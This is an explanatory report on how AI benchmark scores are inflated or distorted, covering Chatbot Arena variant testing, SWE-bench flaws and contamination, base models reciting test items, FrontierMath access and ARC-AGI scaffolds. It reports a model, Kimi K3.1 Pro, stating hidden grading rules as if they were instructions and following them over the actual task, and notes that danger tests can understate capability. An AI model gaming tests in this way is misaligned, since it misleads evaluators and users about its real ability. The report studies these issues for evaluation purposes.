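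To see how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model in the same way, except that Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. GPT-4o judged each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

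Singh and colleagues describe the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. LMArena replied that this gain is not evidence about Arena scores, since ArenaHard is a static benchmark with no human voters. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's human-vote rankings. But a correlation across existing models may not hold for a model trained on Arena's own conversations, and the researchers did not test the three copies with human voters. The experiment is good evidence that benchmark-targeted tuning works on this style of question, but it did not measure the effect on the live leaderboard.

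It also doesn't show whether the tuned copies were better in general. The flat MMLU scores suggest they had not gained knowledge, but an exam is a poor measure of how well a model answers everyday requests. The Decoder, a news site, quoted Arena's operators as saying that if testing helps models serve "millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". But Arena's visitors are an unusual sample of people. In 33,000 conversations that Arena released, dozens of questions were about Star Trek and none mentioned Chaucer.

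### The Llama 4 that ranked second

Meta's public entry, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was a different version from the Maverick model that people could download. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which does not name the company, a provider tested 27 private variants and then made one model public in second place. LMArena said in a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version to the site.

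*Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that this version ranked 32nd on 12 April, and cautions that the gaps between models' scores are often marginal. But luck is unlikely to explain a fall of 30 places. The best of 27 equal variants would gain about 13 points by chance after 3,000 votes, and in Cohere's experiment a gap of 17 points contained only four other models. The fall doesn't show that the experimental model's score was wrong, since Arena's voters may really have preferred it, but that score was for a model that Meta's users did not get.

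Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he said the team used different models for different benchmarks. This selective reporting is broader than picking one Arena variant, because there may be no single model that achieved all the published scores.

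### Rule changes up to late 2026

Singh and colleagues asked the operators to publish the score of every variant, including private ones, and to limit how many a company could test at once, for instance to three. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, similarly asked for a note beside each leading model giving the number of variants its developer had tried and the scores of those it did not release.

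The operators, who now call the site Arena, have not adopted either proposal. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's policy in force in late October 2026, still lets companies test multiple variants "subject to our system's constraints", and Arena sends them the results privately. A company can also withdraw an unreleased model partway through a test, but Arena will not stop a test of a public model once it has begun.

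LMArena did change how it presents scores. In reply to the study, it had promised that if a company tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the "preliminary" tag introduced in September 2025 covers every model that a company first tested anonymously. The tag stays until the model has "enough" new votes, but the policy does not say how many that is. The tag warns readers about the part of a score that is due to luck but does not remove it, as counting only votes cast after release would. Arena did something like this in July 2026, when it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onward, though the changelog gives no reason.

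The rules now also address what happened with Llama 4. A company can get a model listed shortly before its general release, but Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the April version of the policy, requires the company to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

The operators also changed how they count votes. In July 2025 they began giving less weight to battles between models that meet often, which widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties. In May 2026 they started counting votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into battles. They found that voters in these battles favored the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if a model from the same developer had written the earlier part of the conversation, so they adjusted the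 scores for both effects. Since June 2026 Arena has also ranked AI agents partly by users' behavior, such as how often they download the files an agent makes or ask it to try again.

### A popularity ranking as a guide to danger tests

Arena measures which answers its visitors prefer, so a model's rank there is no evidence of whether it has crossed a dangerous capability threshold. A threshold also requires an absolute measure of ability, and Arena scores are only relative. Adding 100 points to every model's score would leave all the predicted win rates unchanged.

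The best-of-N calculation also applies to danger tests, where a developer can select the lowest score as well as the highest. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally capable versions of a model on 100 dangerous tasks, and each has a true success rate of 50%. The lowest of the 27 scores will average about 40%. If the developer releases that version and reports its score, the report will understate the model's true success rate by about a fifth. A team could easily make this mistake honestly, by believing that the lowest-scoring version was the one whose safety training had worked best. Running the chosen version again on new tasks would correct the error, just as new votes do on Arena.

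Arena's rule that the tested and released models must be identical would also be useful in tests for dangerous capabilities, but it is not enough for a model with downloadable weights. Anyone can train such a model further, so a developer that tests only the version it releases may miss what the model could do after more training.

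## Coding benchmarks that leaked into training

A coding benchmark is a more natural guide to dangerous ability than Chatbot Arena because software tests whether the answer works, instead of voters choosing the answer they prefer. OpenAI describes tracking and forecasting progress in autonomous software engineering as an important part of its Preparedness Framework in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). This progress matters for safety partly because a model that can do an engineer's work unaided could speed up the development of its successors.

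From August 2024, the standard measure of this skill was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI had selected. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 because many of the tasks had faulty tests and leading models had learned some of the answers in training. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation five months later.

### A task and its hidden tests

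The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task starts from a real bug report or request that the project's developers later resolved. The model gets the text of the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and it writes a change to the code. Its change has to pass every test in two sets that the model cannot see. The tests in one set fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. Those in the other set pass on both versions, so they catch changes that break something else.

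SWE-bench grades a model's fix by running the project's own tests. This is easy and objective, but the project's developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, and a different fix that works just as well can fail them. The developers' fix is also on the public web, where companies collect training data. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified to deal with faulty tests. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

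### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months before the audit, the best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting the score. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found that 59.4% of these tasks had flaws serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

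About 35% of the audited tasks had tests that were too narrow. In one task, from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that names the function something else fails. Another 19% had tests that were too wide. In one, from the mathematics library SymPy, the description covers only one of three problems that the developers fixed in a single change, but the tests check all three.

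OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it audited, but it audited only tasks that a strong model struggled with, where broken tests are concentrated. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the full 500. The audit left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. Tests too lax to catch a wrong answer would mostly be in that group, so OpenAI was far more likely to find errors that lower scores than errors that raise them.

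If the 82 or so flawed tasks were impossible, no model could score above about 84% without leaked answers. A forecaster who saw the best score level off near 81% might conclude that progress in AI programming was slowing, when the models were running out of tasks they could pass. For a safety team, the flawed tasks would mask further gains in capability.

Contamination, by contrast, raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen over the previous six months. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`. The task description does not explicitly specify this parameter, so an engineer who had never seen the later version of Django would have had to guess it. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that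 Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

A test with an unstated requirement penalizes a model that works from the description alone and rewards one that remembers the official fix. The two faults therefore do not cancel out, and the size and direction of the error depend on what each model saw in training.

To find out how widespread the problem was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview on every task. GPT-5 had each task's description, fix and tests, and 15 turns to draw out details. All three models had memorized some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini reproduced the code change, including the line numbers. Claude reproduced four lines of code that a fix had removed, along with the comment above them. GPT-5.2 reconstructed a fix from a fragment of its description.

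GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed some of them, though OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI also chose which transcripts to publish, and it does not say how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized. The transcripts show that models from three rival companies had learned some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores. They also don't show that anyone trained on the benchmark deliberately, since a model trained on Django's current source code would learn the fix anyway.

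### SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, and OpenAI's memory probe had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in it. On its 731 public tasks, leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) dates that report to July 2026.

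An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents that could run the code investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision; 200 were judged broken. Five software engineers per task reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. This time it also found tests that were too lax, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

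If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of those, even if it passed every sound one. Lax tests explain some of those passes. The rest would take a lucky guess about an unstated requirement, or memory of the answer. But even if every broken task had gone from fail to pass, that would account for only about 30 of the 57 points gained. The other 27 must come from real improvement or from memory of sound tasks, and OpenAI's audit does not separate the two.

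OpenAI writes that faulty evaluations like these can misrepresent safety cases, which are developers' arguments that a model is safe to deploy. But it doesn't name any decision that either benchmark changed.

Developers had already seen signs of memorization. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI included a note about it beside the SWE-Bench Pro score when it announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and that Anthropic's announcement for Claude Opus 4.7 had a similar footnote. Both companies still reported the scores. Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard have an audit trail, including a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. OpenAI has not published its task-by-task verdicts for either benchmark, so outsiders cannot exclude the broken tasks and recalculate old scores.

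### Telling tuning from contamination

A high score can come from tuning a model towards the benchmark, from contamination, or from both. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) describes a different sign of each. A model tuned this way scores well on the benchmark but worse on altered or newly written tasks of the same kind. A contaminated model can reproduce exact test items that are not in its prompt.

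Exact reproduction of a long, arbitrary text is much stronger evidence of contamination than a falling score on new tasks, because it has almost no innocent explanation. A contaminated model will do worse on new tasks, but scores can also fall for other reasons, such as the new tasks being harder. Failure to reproduce the text proves little, however, because a model can learn from an answer without being able to recite it.

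### Modified versions of familiar tasks

Qin and colleagues looked for evidence of tuning using DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark. The research group Epoch AI explains that DeepSWE's makers wrote 113 tasks from scratch and never contributed the solutions to the public projects concerned, and that its grading programs check what the code does, not how the model wrote it. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis has replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in two of its indices. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks, for instance by requiring lowercase filenames. It updates the reference solutions and tests to match.

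Qin and colleagues ran two models on both versions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell 13.3 points, from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%. With 89 tasks and several attempts at each, chance is unlikely to explain drops that large.

It is less clear whether tuning explains the drops. An extra requirement can make a task harder even for a programmer who has never seen the original. When scores fell on Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet test, greater difficulty was the more likely explanation. The two coding models' scores also fell by similar amounts, as they would if the tasks had become harder. A fairer test would measure how much the changes hinder human engineers, or a model trained before DeepSWE existed.

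Drops that differ between models are more suspicious. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares six models on two versions of the company's own coding benchmark. On version 1.1, they all scored between 47.0% and 54.6%. On version 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 lost 9 points, while SWE-2, which had been 4.6 points behind it, lost 26. Longer tasks could also explain this difference, because the reference solutions in version 2.0 change 89% more lines of code on average, and a model that does well on short tasks may be bad at long ones.

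### Hidden grading rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests AI agents on tasks they complete through a computer's command line, with hidden tests used for grading. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research examined what Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote as it worked. According to Qin and colleagues, the two researchers found that in 23.3% of its attempts, the model stated rules that exist only in the hidden tests as though they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did so. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule.

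Qin and colleagues repeated the investigation with one attempt per task. K3.1 Pro produced apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%), and Kimi K3 did so on one. They also wrote the first words of the model's reasoning so that it began listing its instructions. K3.1 Pro then produced hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for Kimi K3.

One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but does not specify how high or low each voice may go. K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Some of the counted cases may not be leaks, because a musically trained model could guess roughly suitable ranges and the AI judge that did the counting could be wrong. The older model's lower counts give an idea of how often that happens, and guessing does not easily explain why K3.1 Pro's counts are higher.

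In another task, on measuring radioactivity in food, K3.1 Pro considered an additional correction that seemed to make physical sense. It then concluded that its instructions ruled out the correction, although they didn't, and gave an answer that passed the hidden test. A chemist who asked for the same calculation would have got a result shaped by a rule from a test that had nothing to do with their request.

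字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 at its October launch, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Qin and colleagues found hidden rules on about 14% of the tasks they checked, so in the extreme case these could account for the whole 7.5-point lead. The true effect is probably smaller, because K3.1 Pro would have passed some of those tasks anyway and may have failed others despite knowing the rule. Artificial Analysis ran the benchmark itself and got 67%. An independent rerun can catch a misreported score, but a contaminated model has the same unfair advantage in the rerun.

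### Base models that recite the test

The clearest evidence comes from base models. These have been through the first and largest stage of training, on huge amounts of text, but not the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. A base model continues whatever text it gets, so researchers usually test one by showing it a few solved questions followed by an unsolved one, and cut it off after its answer.

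Qin and colleagues let four base models keep writing past a test question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often wrote out the next questions in the test, in order, with the correct answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, it reproduced one problem including the original's misspelling "examble". Qin and colleagues counted an item as leaked only if the model produced the full question, every option and the reference answer, ignoring differences in spacing and capitalization. By that standard, ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, 85.4% of OpenBookQA (elementary science questions) and 80.1% of GSM8K (school arithmetic problems).

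They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong and leaving the total number of items unchanged.

| Base model | Original average | Average with no credit for leaked items | Share of HumanEval leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | 96.3% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | 73.8% |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 9.1% |

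ERNIE falls from first place to last. Hy3-preview and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lose only 1.3 and 1.5 points because they recited few items, and some of that loss does not come from contamination. One of the 20 benchmarks, WinoGrande, consists of pairs of sentences that differ by a word and have opposite answers, so a model given one sentence can often write the other. All four models "leaked" 13% to 14% of it. Leaving WinoGrande out of the adjustment would cut the two smaller losses by about half a point each.

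The adjusted score is conservative because it is calculated as if the model could not have answered any leaked question without having seen it. ERNIE's GSM8K score drops to 17%, but a model that does well on graduate-level science can surely solve more than 17% of school arithmetic problems. The published figures can also be used to estimate ERNIE's accuracy on only the items it did not recite.

| Benchmark | Share leaked | Original score | Score with no credit for leaked items | Accuracy on the other items |
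|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 87% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 34.6% | 59.2% | 32.8% | 50% |

On GPQA, ERNIE answered 76% of the leaked questions correctly but 50% of the others. The other three models scored about 50% on the whole test. Contamination seems to have added about 9 points to ERNIE's score on GPQA, 5 on GSM8K and perhaps 1 on OpenBookQA, where the questions are easy for a modern model. The same calculation for all 20 benchmarks gives ERNIE an average of about 84, which would keep it in first place.

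That estimate is probably too generous, because ERNIE may have trained on many items that it did not recite. Only six HumanEval problems remain, too few to support a conclusion. HumanEval+ uses the same problems with more demanding tests, and its result depends heavily on how a leak is defined. ERNIE recited 98.8% of its questions but only 6.1% of its reference solutions, so the strict rule removes little of a score that contamination has almost certainly affected. ERNIE's real average therefore lies between about 69 and 84, and its rank among the four models is unknown. A fairer ranking would compare all four on the items that none of them recited.

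### GSM1k and training on the test task

Researchers had run into both problems with earlier models. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K, written by people without help from language models. They matched the two sets on the number of steps in a solution, the size of the answers and the share of problems that people could solve, to guard against the objection that the new test is merely harder.

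Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and in several model families nearly every size did worse. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests partial memorization, but the relationship was only moderate. Some of the overfitted models may have trained on imitations of GSM8K rather than on the test itself.

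Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt studied that kind of training in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). They were concerned that developers do different amounts of it, which makes comparisons between their models unfair, like comparing two pupils when only one has practiced on past exam papers. They did not treat the training itself as cheating.

Researchers compared more than 50 base models and found that those released after November 2023 beat older ones trained with the same amount of computation by about 7 points on MMLU and more than 15 on GSM8K. They then trained every model further on the same task-related data, such as multiple-choice questions for MMLU, before testing it. The older models improved much more than the newer ones and the gap practically disappeared, which suggests that the newer models had already trained on more data of this kind.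 A second experiment supported this explanation. The newer models had no clear advantage on two other benchmarks in their usual form, but gained one when the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice in the style of MMLU.

This correction does not remove contamination. If one model has memorized the answers, it will still score higher after every model gets the same practice. Outsiders also need permission and computing power to train a model further, and for most of the strongest models they have neither. When they have both, as with open-weight models, the method distinguishes a better model from one that has only had more practice.

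Extra training can also reveal ability that an ordinary test hides. Small models often score about 25% on MMLU, the same as guessing among four options, and the ability seems to appear suddenly in larger models. After the extra training, much smaller models scored above chance, and scores rose more gradually with size. The small models' low scores were partly due to a lack of practice with the format. A test for dangerous capabilities could hide a model's knowledge in the same way if its format were unfamiliar, and someone who wanted to misuse the model could supply the missing practice cheaply.

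### When tuning creates real ability

A developer accused of tuning can reply that training on programming tasks is meant to make a model better at programming, and it often does. If a company trains a model on thousands of home-made bug reports and the model then fixes bugs in projects it has never seen, the score reflects real ability, even if the training closely resembled the test. How the model learned matters even less for a safety decision, because a model that learned to write working exploits by training for a benchmark is as dangerous as one that learned another way.

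A gain from tuning is real, rather than inflated, if it carries over to new tasks. GSM1k is a good template for testing this because its problems were new and matched the old ones in difficulty. If a tuned model gains 20 points on the old test and 18 on the new one, nearly all of the gain is real. If it gains only 3 on the new one, most of the gain was specific to the old test. MaxxBench changes a detail of a familiar task to check whether the model is solving the problem or repeating a known solution, but the result is hard to interpret without some measure of how much harder the change makes the task.

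Sometimes the gain carries over only partly, perhaps to new Python bugs but not to bugs in other languages. This ability is real but narrow, and its importance depends on the capability threshold. OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity requires working attacks on many well-defended systems, so skill with one kind of software would not meet it, although that skill could still do harm.

Benchmark developers can build in this check from the start by publishing some tasks and keeping the rest private. If models begin to do better on the public tasks than on the private ones, tuning or contamination is the likely reason, provided the two groups were equally hard. But with only 24 tasks, the gap would have to reach about 23 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, for a model that solves about half the tasks and attempts each one once. The check would therefore miss an error as large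 as any estimated above for ERNIE.

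## FrontierMath, ARC-AGI and the use of held-out problems

FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both rely on private problems to keep answers out of training data. In December 2024 OpenAI announced record scores on both for a new model, o3. The version of o3 released in April 2025 scored far lower on both. Leaked answers are only one possible reason for the drop, and held-out problems don't rule out several others. FrontierMath's protection against leaks was also incomplete, because OpenAI had paid for the problems and had most of the answers.

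### Who could see FrontierMath

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 with more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the best models at the time solved under 2% of the problems. The model submits a short program that returns the answer, so software can grade the answer. Contributors signed confidentiality agreements, and many believed the problems would stay fully private.

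In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that contributors had not known who was paying. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 core problems and owned them. It had the statements and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalizing. For those, it would get only the statements. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

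Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November launch but got permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December. It then acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper, but did not explain who had access to the problems until January. The contract had always allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but Epoch told only some of them.

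Epoch had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out that a company with the answers could keep to such an agreement and still score dozens of small experimental models on the test, then keep the training methods that do best. This is adaptive overfitting. If Epoch alone had the answers, OpenAI would get a score only when Epoch ran a test.

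### Two scores for o3

OpenAI said in December 2024 that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, while most rivals scored around 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. On 18 April 2025 Epoch published its own test of the released model, which scored about 10%. Dataconomy reported that OpenAI's published results had included a lower-bound score matching Epoch's, and that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had attributed the 25% to "aggressive test-time compute settings".

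Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the difference between OpenAI's and Epoch's o3 scores. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold or more computing time. It also tested o3 on 180 problems from an early version of the benchmark, whereas Epoch used 290. Finally, the released model was different from the one OpenAI had tested in December.

The change of problems can explain only part of the drop. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If all 180 were among Epoch's 290 and o3 had failed the other 110, it would still have scored 16%. If Epoch's set left out ten of the solved problems because they had since been made public, the score could have been as low as 12%, the minimum possible.

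Computing time could explain much more of the gap, and would explain all of it if OpenAI got its lower-bound score from the same model with less computing time. A smaller model, o3-mini, had a similar gap. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* gives its scores as 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch's. Epoch offered the same explanations for this gap.

None of this rules out tuning. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on held-out problems.

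### Comparing seen and unseen problems

If OpenAI's access had inflated its scores, its models should do better on the problems OpenAI could see than on equally hard ones it could not. Epoch has made this comparison for several later models. By 2026 OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in the three original tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, a harder set added in July 2025. Epoch withheld both the statements and the solutions for the other 20. This is a better holdout than the original, because a company that has only the statements can still hire mathematicians to solve them.

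The results below come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Model | Problems | Solved, solutions visible to OpenAI | Solved, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
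| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

The last row is the only one where the model scored higher on the problems OpenAI could see than on the held-out ones, by 10 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −4 to +25 points, so the result is consistent with anything from no inflation to a large amount. Most of the uncertainty comes from the holdout set, which has only 53 problems. The model's 42% score on it has a margin of error of 13 points, and Epoch would need to hold out roughly 160 problems to distinguish a 10-point gap from chance.

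In Tier 4, every model did better on the 20 held-out problems, which OpenAI had never seen, than on the other 28. Epoch correctly concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's result that there was no evidence of overfitting, but the comparison could hide overfitting because the held-out problems are probably easier. Chance would produce a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's only about 3% of the time, and keeping a problem secret doesn't make it easier. If an untuned model would have solved only 10% of the visible problems, a score of 18% would be inflated by eight points, but this comparison wouldn't reveal it as long as the model scored higher on the held-out problems.

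Comparison with a rival's model could correct for differences in difficulty, because no other company has access to any of the private problems. If both models score 30 points higher on the held-out problems, difficulty explains the gap. If the rival's model scores 40 points higher and OpenAI's only 30, the ten-point difference may be due to OpenAI's access. But with 20 problems in one group, a difference of that size could again be due to chance.

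The economist Paul Romer wrote of the "collapse" of FrontierMath in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. Later scores show no sign that OpenAI's access ruined the benchmark, but they are for models that came after o3, so they cannot settle whether tuning contributed to o3's 25% score.

### ARC-AGI and the o3 preview

Each puzzle in the original ARC-AGI shows a few grids of colored squares before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

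The organizers, a nonprofit called ARC Prize, divide the puzzles by who can see them. Anyone can download the public ones, which include a training set and 400 evaluation tasks. The fully private tasks are for contest entries. Melanie Mitchell explains in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* that the organizers created a separate, semi-private set because many people wanted to test commercial models. These models run on their developers' servers, so every test sends the tasks to the developer, and the organizers did not want to expose the private tasks. According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC Prize reports record scores only on semi-private and private tasks.

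OpenAI invited ARC Prize to test a preview of o3 on 100 semi-private tasks. It scored 75.7% with six samples per task, at about $26 a task, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, at about $4,560 a task or $456,000 in all. A person would solve a task for about $5. The o3 costs are the current estimates in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize has revised them twice, using the prices of other OpenAI models.

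OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training set. The rules allowed this, but it is benchmark-targeted tuning. The semi-private score shows that the model could solve puzzles it had never seen, but not how well it would have done without practice on hundreds of similar ones. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

The released o3 scored much lower than the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium on the semi-private test set. OpenAI confirmed that the released version was a different model, tuned for chat and other products. It had not been directly trained on ARC-AGI, and customers could not buy as much computing time as the preview had used. Any of these changes could have lowered the score. Separating their effects would require testing the same model with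 and without the ARC training, using both small and large amounts of computing time.

ARC Prize also tested the released o3 on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle set it had introduced in March 2025. The model scored 1.9% and 2.9% at the same two settings, at a cost of $1.22 and $2.52 per task. Very little of its ability on the older puzzles therefore carried over, though the newer ones are harder by design.

At the high setting, o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 original tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize kept this result off its leaderboard because the easier tasks tended to finish first. Counting the unanswered tasks as wrong would have lowered the score to about 30%. A held-out set does not prevent this kind of bias, which comes from deciding which attempts to count.

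### The same model in two scaffolds

More recent results show how much the scaffold can matter. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two set-ups on the semi-private games. In the standard set-up, which is the same for every company, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other set-up also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations.

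At the high reasoning setting, Astra scored 54.8% in the standard set-up, at a cost of $40,705, and 99.9% in the other, at a cost of $18,817. The scaffold alone therefore raised the score by 45 points, three times the gap between o3's two FrontierMath scores, and cut the cost by more than half. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9%.

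Both scores are accurate for their own set-up. The score from the standard set-up is fairer for ranking companies, but in a danger test it would understate what a model can do with the better software. A test that allows little computing time has the same problem, since a well-funded attacker might be able to buy or steal more.

### How private problems leak

When an evaluator tests a company's model on a private problem, the company receives the statement but not the answer. The company's privacy rules may prevent anyone there from reading the statement, but the evaluator has to trust those rules. Epoch is in this position whenever it tests an OpenAI model on the 20 Tier 4 problems that it withholds from OpenAI.

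If a model's weights are downloadable, an evaluator can test it without sending the held-out problems to its developer. Epoch tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on the servers of another company, Fireworks, to keep the problems secure. It first checked on public benchmarks that the model did as well there as on DeepSeek's own service. But Fireworks' servers failed so often that Epoch had to use a random sample of 100 problems, which made the score less precise.

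Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, because few people can check the problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that the update addressed errors in 42% of all problems, and that of the 50 problems in Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed 7.

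As on SWE-bench Verified, the faulty problems had probably been masking progress. In an October 2025 article listed in *AI in math*, Epoch estimated that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of then-current models. Faulty problems may explain much of that apparent limit. Both of o3's scores came from the uncorrected problems, so its true ability may have been higher than either score suggests.

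### From a disputed 25% to saturation

When FrontierMath Tier 4 opened in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, Epoch declared it saturated. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports scores on the corrected version of 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 90.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which correspond to 34, 37 and 40 correct answers on 41 private problems. Astra also solved the last problem that no model had solved. The problem's author, Jay Pantone, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was close to his own.

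Astra's result does not show that o3's 25% was accurate in December 2024, because Astra is a different model, tested almost two years later. Scores from OpenAI's rivals are better evidence about the original suspicion. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 38% on Tiers 1–3 in Epoch's own test by January 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within three problems of Astra on Tier 4. Neither Google nor Anthropic had OpenAI's access to the problems, so a high score on FrontierMath clearly does not require it.

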